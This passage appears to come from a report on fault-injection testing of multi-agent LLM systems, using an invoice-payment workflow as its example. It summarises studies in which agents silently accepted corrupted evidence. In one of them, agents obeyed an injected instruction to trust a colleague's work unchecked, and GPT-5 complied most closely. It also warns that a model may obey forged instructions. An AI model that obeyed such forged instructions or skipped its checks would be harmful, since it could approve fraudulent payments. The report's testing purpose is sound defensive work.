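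Wrong outputs are harder to catch than outright failures. *AgentCheck* (2026) reports tests of five agent set-ups with 12 types of fault, ten tests of each. The agents passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly but only about 48% of those in which it returned bad data. The developers of AgentChaos, a toolkit with 65 fault settings, report a similar pattern. Cut-off and empty replies spread silently and did more harm than more obvious faults, and attempts to diagnose cut-off replies were right only 4.3% of the time. For the invoice, the test that deletes "not checked" is therefore more important than the one that crashes an agent.

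A test must also check the breakpoint itself, not only the final result. In one of the set-ups that Zhou and colleagues tested, every run with a fault ended successfully, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. A second copy of the evidence had reached the last agent and hidden the mistake. Their success measure can also count a run with a correct answer as a failure if the required evidence is missing, so their overall failure rate of 80.2% overstates how often the answers were wrong.

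*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault, including contradictory instructions, into three systems. Given contradictory instructions, each system solved at most about 17% of the tasks it could normally solve. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because nobody can satisfy two incompatible demands, and the right response is to ask. The paper's example, a 10% discount on orders over $100 with a maximum discount of $5, isn't a real contradiction, because a program can satisfy both demands by taking $5 off each of those orders. A tester should use a real contradiction, such as "pay today" and "don't pay before Monday", and count asking the right person as a pass.

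They also told agents to trust a colleague's work without checking it, and then corrupted that work. Two of the systems solved none of their usual tasks. In the third, where a judging agent normally sends faulty answers back, DeepSeek-V3 solved 70.6% and the stronger GPT-5 only 6.3%, because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more closely. A company should run this test on its checking agent and confirm that the payment tool still rejects the payment.

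Duplicate messages are the easiest fault to handle if a program does it. In the one system where Jia and colleagues could test this, fixed filters removed repeated and circular messages, and the system kept more than 93% of its successes. Zhou and colleagues found that duplicated network packets never reached the agents as duplicate messages, but software retries always did. Tests for duplicates should therefore trigger a real retry instead of disturbing the network.

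No single protection covers all four faults. In a separate test by Zhou and colleagues, resending lost messages and suppressing duplicates repaired 72 of 106 failures. Checking the evidence and fetching it again repaired the other 34 but none of the 72. Fetching again worked in all 18 runs where only the first delivery was corrupt, and in none of the 18 where the repeat delivery had the same fault. Confirming the account by email fails for the same reason if the forger is the one who replies.

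The best arrangement of agents also depends on the fault. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang and colleagues (2025) made some agents produce errors. Hierarchical teams lost the least performance, 5.5% compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, hierarchies succeeded in only 3.2% of runs with a fault and chains in 3.3%, while teams with a second route to the final agent succeeded in 53.0%. The results probably differ because other agents can correct a colleague's error but can't replace a message that had only one route. The second route also carried a copy made before the fault, which guaranteed it an advantage. Changing the model repaired at most 4.5% of the failures.

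Existing tools don't yet test how breakpoints interfere with each other, so the company has to write these tests itself. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults into messages, model calls and tool calls, but lists workflow and coordination faults as future work. Six breakpoints form 15 pairs, and testing each pair in both orders takes 30 tests. Most of these tests involve only timers, flags and records, so they need no model and give the same result every time.

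Tests that depend on a model's judgement need many repetitions. If the checking agent catches the altered digit in 20 of 20 runs, it could still miss up to about 14% of such errors, at 95% confidence. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running fault-injection experiments at least monthly, with written criteria for acceptable results. AWS also advises blocking a new version if it handles failures worse than the old one. In the invoice workflow, any change of model should count as a new version, because a new model may obey a forged instruction that the old one ignored.
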